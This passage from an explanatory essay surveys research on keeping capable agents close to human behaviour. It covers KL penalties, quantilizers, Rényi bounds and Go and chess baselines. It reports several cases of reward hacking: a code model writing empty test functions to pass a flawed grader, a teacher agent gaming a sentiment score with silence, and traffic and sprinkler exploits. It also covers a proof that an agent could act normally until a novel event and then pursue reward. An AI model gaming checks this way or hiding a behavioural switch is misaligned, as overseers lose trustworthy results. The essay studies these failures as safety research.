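Other methods look at behavior as well as move quality. Keren describes neural networks trained to recognize violations, and suggests using models such as Maia as a baseline, so that suspicious play shows up as a consistent departure from human habits or from the player's own record. Without such a baseline, counting how often a player's moves match an engine's can mislead, especially if an investigator picks the most suspicious games afterward.

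Like the blind tests described earlier, Regan's test would catch a superhuman agent even if its style were perfectly human, because it makes so few mistakes. The projections suggest that playing at this strength may require only a modest departure from human play. Between ratings of 2500 and 3050, the rate of matching the engine's first choice rises by about 11 percentage points, and a player rated 3050 still chooses a different move about a third of the time.

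### Human play has changed too

The moves of the programs in the first table were compared with human games from a particular period, and people have since studied those programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million decisions made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. Decision quality improved significantly after such programs appeared, and an increase in novel decisions may explain part of the improvement.

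Players can improve their moves without matching the program's choices more often. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, defines a "Human-AI Gap" as the amount by which the program's choice beats the player's. A player can narrow that gap by choosing a move that differs from the program's but is nearly as good.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, instead measured the "strategic tension" of positions, which is high when one move can affect the fate of several groups of stones and disputed areas at once. They added stones at random and recorded which parts of the board changed together in KataGo's predictions of who would end up owning each point.

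Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and their tension is close to that of games by Leela Zero, a self-play program. AlphaGo can't be the only cause, because the rise began after 2008, when weaker Go programs were improving. Tension then peaked between 2016 and 2019 and settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues note that earlier research found professional openings followed a similar timeline, changing fastest just after AlphaGo and then stabilizing.

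In a group of games between various tournament Go engines, the programs played farther from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly away from the engines on all three measures. Leela Zero's play is nearly human on these measures, so a program can play superhuman Go without being unusual in these ways.

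Tension is a limited measure of closeness to superhuman play. Random moves produce even more tension for most of the game, and two players can create equally tense positions with entirely different moves.

An agent's measured distance from people can depend on when the human games were played. Suppose professionals played a certain opening move 1% of the time in 2015 and 30% of the time a few years later. An agent that always plays it diverges by 4.6 nats from the earlier players in that position, but by only 1.2 nats from the later ones. The professional games that Jacob and colleagues used for training and testing end in 2016, so their match rates for KataGo are weak evidence of how it compares with professionals today.

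This change may have depended on programs being free to depart from human play. An agent trained to stay close to how professionals played in 2015 would rarely have made the unfamiliar moves that later players learned from.

### The smallest distance is still unknown

No known study has looked for the policy closest to human play among those stronger than the best people. Self-play programs are strong enough, but they were not trained to stay close to human play, so their distance from it shows only how far those particular agents happened to move. AlphaGo Master, which did use human data, beat top professionals 60–0 online, but Silver and colleagues do not report how often it matched human moves. *Matilda* combines a human model with a superhuman engine, but it is trained to predict elite players, not to beat them.

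In theory, an agent that scores 90% against an anchor exactly as strong as the best people must diverge from it by at least 0.37 nats per game, or about 0.004 nats per move if it makes 100 moves. Regan's projections imply a larger figure for chess. A 3050-rated agent that matches the engine as often as they predict would differ from a 2500-rated player by at least 0.024 nats per move, or about one nat over 40 moves. An agent designed to stay close to human play might diverge less, for example by choosing the most human of several nearly perfect moves.

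There is no comparable upper limit because tests of superhuman programs report top-1 accuracy, not cross-entropy. Researchers could find one by running the test suggested earlier for KataGo's 9-dan configuration and also raising the penalty weight until the program only just beats top professionals.

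## Whether a small divergence keeps behavior acceptable

If a strong agent can stay near human behavior, it may also stay about as harmless as people are. This argument for anchored agents rests on four premises:

1. People rarely do the harmful thing in question.
2. An agent with a small divergence from its anchor can't do it much more often than the anchor would.
3. The anchor gives the harmful thing about as little probability as people do.
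4. An agent that chooses much as people do also brings about much the same outcomes.

How rarely people cause harm depends on the kind of harm. Cohen and colleagues require only that the people being imitated can be trusted to avoid the particular outcome at issue. That is plausible for a violent seizure of power, but not for carelessness or flattery, which are common in people and will be about as common in an agent that stays close to them. Scale also matters, because if people give dangerous advice once in a million answers, a model that matches them exactly will give it a thousand times in a billion answers.

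### Quantilizers

The claim about small divergences becomes a theorem for the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks the actions people might take by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, giving those actions the same relative probabilities as people do. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the human distribution. Choosing from the top 10% can multiply expected harm by at most 10, and from the top 1% by at most 100.

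Dropping everything outside the top fraction *q* scales up the remaining probabilities by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. The designers therefore don't have to know in advance which actions are harmful.

Suppose an agent has to raise money for a charity, and one in 1,000 of the plans people would try is a fraud that brings in more than any honest plan. An agent that takes the plan with the highest expected reward always commits the fraud. A quantilizer commits it 1% of the time if it picks from the top 10%, and 10% of the time if it picks from the top 1%. If it picks from the top 0.1% (*q* = 0.001), it always commits the fraud, as the first agent does.

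The guarantee is therefore strongest when the agent only needs to do modestly better than people. If people succeed at a task 10% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can always succeed, provided it can tell which plans will work, and no harm becomes more than ten times as likely. If people succeed once in a million attempts, the same approach can make harm up to a million times as likely.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and people take each step 10% of the time, independently of the others. They complete the plan once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that picks from the top 10% at every step can complete it every time, although no single step has become more than ten times as likely. Applying the same tenfold limit to whole ten-step plans would keep the probability of the harmful one to at most one in a billion,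 but the agent would have to compare complete plans and would gain much less reward.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. It generalizes an approach to repeated games that assumes independent costs. The ten-step plan violates that assumption because the harm comes only from the combination of steps. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers, along with situations where ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

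### KL divergence and the largest probability ratio

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the agent's probability for an action and the anchor's. KL divergence limits only the average log ratio, so an agent can make one action vastly more likely if it takes that action seldom enough. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes both:

*D_α(π‖τ) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ π(a) × (π(a)/τ(a))^(α − 1)*

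This becomes the KL divergence as the order α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Jessicata points out that penalizing the KL divergence gives the exponential tilt, penalizing the logarithm of the largest ratio gives a quantilizer, and values of α in between give a range of compromises.

For each measure, the table shows the highest probability an agent could give to an action that the anchor takes once in a million decisions, if that measure is limited to one nat.

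| Measure limited to one nat | Highest possible probability of the action |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.13% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.00027% |

Under the KL limit, a one-in-a-million act can become a one-in-eleven act. Even a limit of 0.1 nats lets it rise to 1.2%.

A KL penalty can be safer than a KL limit if the reward has a known range. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the exponential tilt can't make any action more than exp(1/λ) times as likely. That factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001 for its own Diplomacy orders, which makes the factor too large to rule out anything.

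But a limit on the ratio restricts brilliant rare moves as much as dangerous ones. A person would choose a move like AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 times, so with a cap of 10, an agent could play it at most once in 1,000.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set the cap from data. They start with a policy known to be safe and record how often its actions break a rule. To estimate how often the new policy would break the rule, they weight each record by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the safe policy's. They raise the cap from a cautious value and stop before the estimate, plus a safety margin, exceeds the risk the user accepts. When the agent runs, it draws actions from the new policy and rejects some to keep the ratio under the cap.

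Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, moderate caution improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The method suits harms common enough to measure. The safety margin counts the next action as a possible failure, so certifying a risk of one in a million takes roughly a million observations, even for an agent that never departs from the safe policy.

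### When the reward has extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a further problem with KL divergence when the reward is wrong. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores an answer 10,000, and the anchor writes that answer once in a million times. An agent that writes it once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10, yet diverges from the anchor by only 0.006 nats. The paper proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, an agent can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at any divergence above zero without being more useful than the anchor.

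Such an agent would still almost always act like its anchor. The result mainly means that a high reward at a low divergence is not evidence of real improvement.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value of an answer, weakening the KL penalty can make the agent as useful as the designers like. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models would overrate. An agent that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise its average reward by only 0.026, so it would have no reason to do this. But errors and true value are probably not independent in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on flawed reward models has worked.

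### What an imitation model allows in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues explain how an agent can stay close to an imitation model and still be far from the people the model imitates. Suppose the model matches people except that 1% of the time it takes an action they never take, and the agent behaves exactly like the model. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the divergence from people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model looks excellent. Yet the agent's divergence from people is infinite. Training an imitation model reduces the divergence from people to the model, which barely rises when the model gives a little probability to things nobody does.

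A careful predictor of human behavior has data on what people do on ordinary days, but not on what they would do after an unprecedented event. It can't rule out that they would start to behave differently, so it has to assign some probability to different behavior. An agent that maximizes reward can then adopt that behavior as its policy.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its divergence from the predictor below a fixed limit. That limit depends on how many bits of program it takes to describe the reward, the event and a few other details. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or, directly, on how much human data the predictor has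 seen.

This is because any program that predicts people well can be given an added instruction to behave as before until the event and then pursue reward. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so human data from before it can't favor either. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the predictor gives the new program about a millionth of the old one's weight. Following the new program forever then adds at most 13.9 nats to the divergence. A realistic instruction would be much longer, but even 1,000 bits would add at most 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

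More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the anchor and the simulated student in a conversation where the agent played the teacher. The agent's reward was an automatic classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

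The agents learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence reliably produced reward. Most of the agents' divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so further empty replies added little divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

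GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. These limits are tight compared with ordinary training, in which the mathematics model described earlier diverged by about 84 nats over 1,000 tokens. Lengthening the conversations under the same total limit left empty replies about as common at 10 nats and made them more common at 20, so a low average divergence per token didn't mean the behavior was normal.

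If the anchor matched people exactly, a divergence of 10 nats would allow behavior seen in roughly one real teacher in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many would stay silent like this, but that is a guess about the data. Some of Mixtral's predictions may also be accurate, since a transcript that already contains several empty replies probably continues with more. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can make one improbable switch and then continue with little extra divergence. It doesn't test whether the same holds for dangerous plans, which may be much harder to describe than silence.

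Their remedy is a different imitation model. It keeps every explanation of human behavior that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations put an action at 5%, 1% and zero, the model gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, the model never gives an action more probability than people do. Limiting the agent's divergence from this model therefore also limits its divergence from people.

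In theory, the requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute such a model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a failure could be catastrophic. They also expect the method to allow only "decently-superhuman performance", because avoiding radically inhuman behavior could rule out better strategies.

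### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

An agent can choose nearly as people do in every situation and still end up in situations that people never reach. Suppose a medical controller chooses between a normal and a slightly lower dose of insulin, and its anchor picks each half the time. An agent that picks the lower dose 60% of the time diverges by only 0.02 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, it has given about 600 low doses instead of 500. Chance would typically move the anchor's total by only about 16, so the patient's condition could be far outside anything the anchor produces. A single unusual choice can also lead to a situation people never reach if it can't be undone.

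In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore penalize divergence in the situations an agent visits as well as in the actions it takes. They call a *proxy reward* reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the anchor's behavior. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than the anchor.

They tested this in five environments:

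- In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the agent's cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the true goal is health, but the proxy puts more weight on the price of insulin.
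- A language model learns from a small reward model, while a larger one supplies the true reward.
- In a simple grid, a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/τ − 1 under the agent's behavior. It grows much faster than KL when the agent does something rare. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²).

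| Environment | Anchor | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevent the disasters in the "no penalty" column. But in the glucose and pandemic tasks, the usual penalty on actions leaves the agent no better, or barely better, than its anchor. Adding situations to the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the glucose task, while switching to χ² matters more in the tomato grid. For glucose, the χ² penalty on situations and actions recovers about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. For the pandemic it recovers only about 11%, and even the best penalty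 there, a KL penalty on situations alone, recovers only about 21%.

For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty weights and reported the one that achieved the highest true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward can't choose this way, so they should expect somewhat worse results.

For a language model that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. In that task, a χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds to differ when developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

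They also prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and improvements are measured in standard deviations under the anchor, then

*true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r*

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.25. If the correlation is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no penalty based only on actions can provide such a guarantee, because a small change in actions can lead to arbitrarily bad situations.

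In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither guarantee covers situations that the anchor never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there. Both methods must also estimate how often the agent and the anchor reach each situation, and Liu and colleagues found that errors in this estimate can undo much of the benefit.

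### What penalties achieve in practice

In online discussions, some alignment researchers argue that a KL penalty does little beyond keeping a model's text natural. The model could still write fluent, ordinary paragraphs that lead step by step to an exploit. Another objection is that people want some unusual behavior from a capable agent. They would welcome a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps that no person would have taken.

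Tests on language models show that the penalty does more than keep text fluent, but it also has a drawback. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without error, even if it tested nothing. The table shows results under the instructions used in training.

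| Method | Correct solutions | Solutions that exploit the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| KL penalty under default instructions only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploit but also most of the gain in accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise argues that penalties on individual tokens curb reward hacking but restrict the model too much.

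The method in the last row kept most of the gain. It lets the model change freely under its training instructions and penalizes divergence only when the model answers without special instructions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit less likely everywhere, so the model rarely found it and training rarely reinforced it. The accuracy figures vary by several points between runs, and a weaker ordinary penalty might also have kept more of the gain.

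*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a similar result from penalizing changes only in how the model predicts the text of the prompt, which left its answers free to diverge. The model exploited the reward less than 3% of the time on three tasks, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and its true accuracy was as good or better. If a model can write very different answers without exploiting the reward more, its total divergence is a poor measure of its safety.

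A method can also help keep behavior acceptable without using closeness. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits tend to be narrow peaks, where a small change to the model would lose much of the reward. Their method steers training toward flatter regions. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including one in which the model had learned to fool an automatic judge. It doesn't protect against an exploit that works over a broad, flat region.

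These tests all involve exploits that models found during training and that researchers could count. They are good evidence that penalties reduce such exploits, but weak evidence about how an agent behaves in new situations after training, which is the case that worries Cohen and colleagues.
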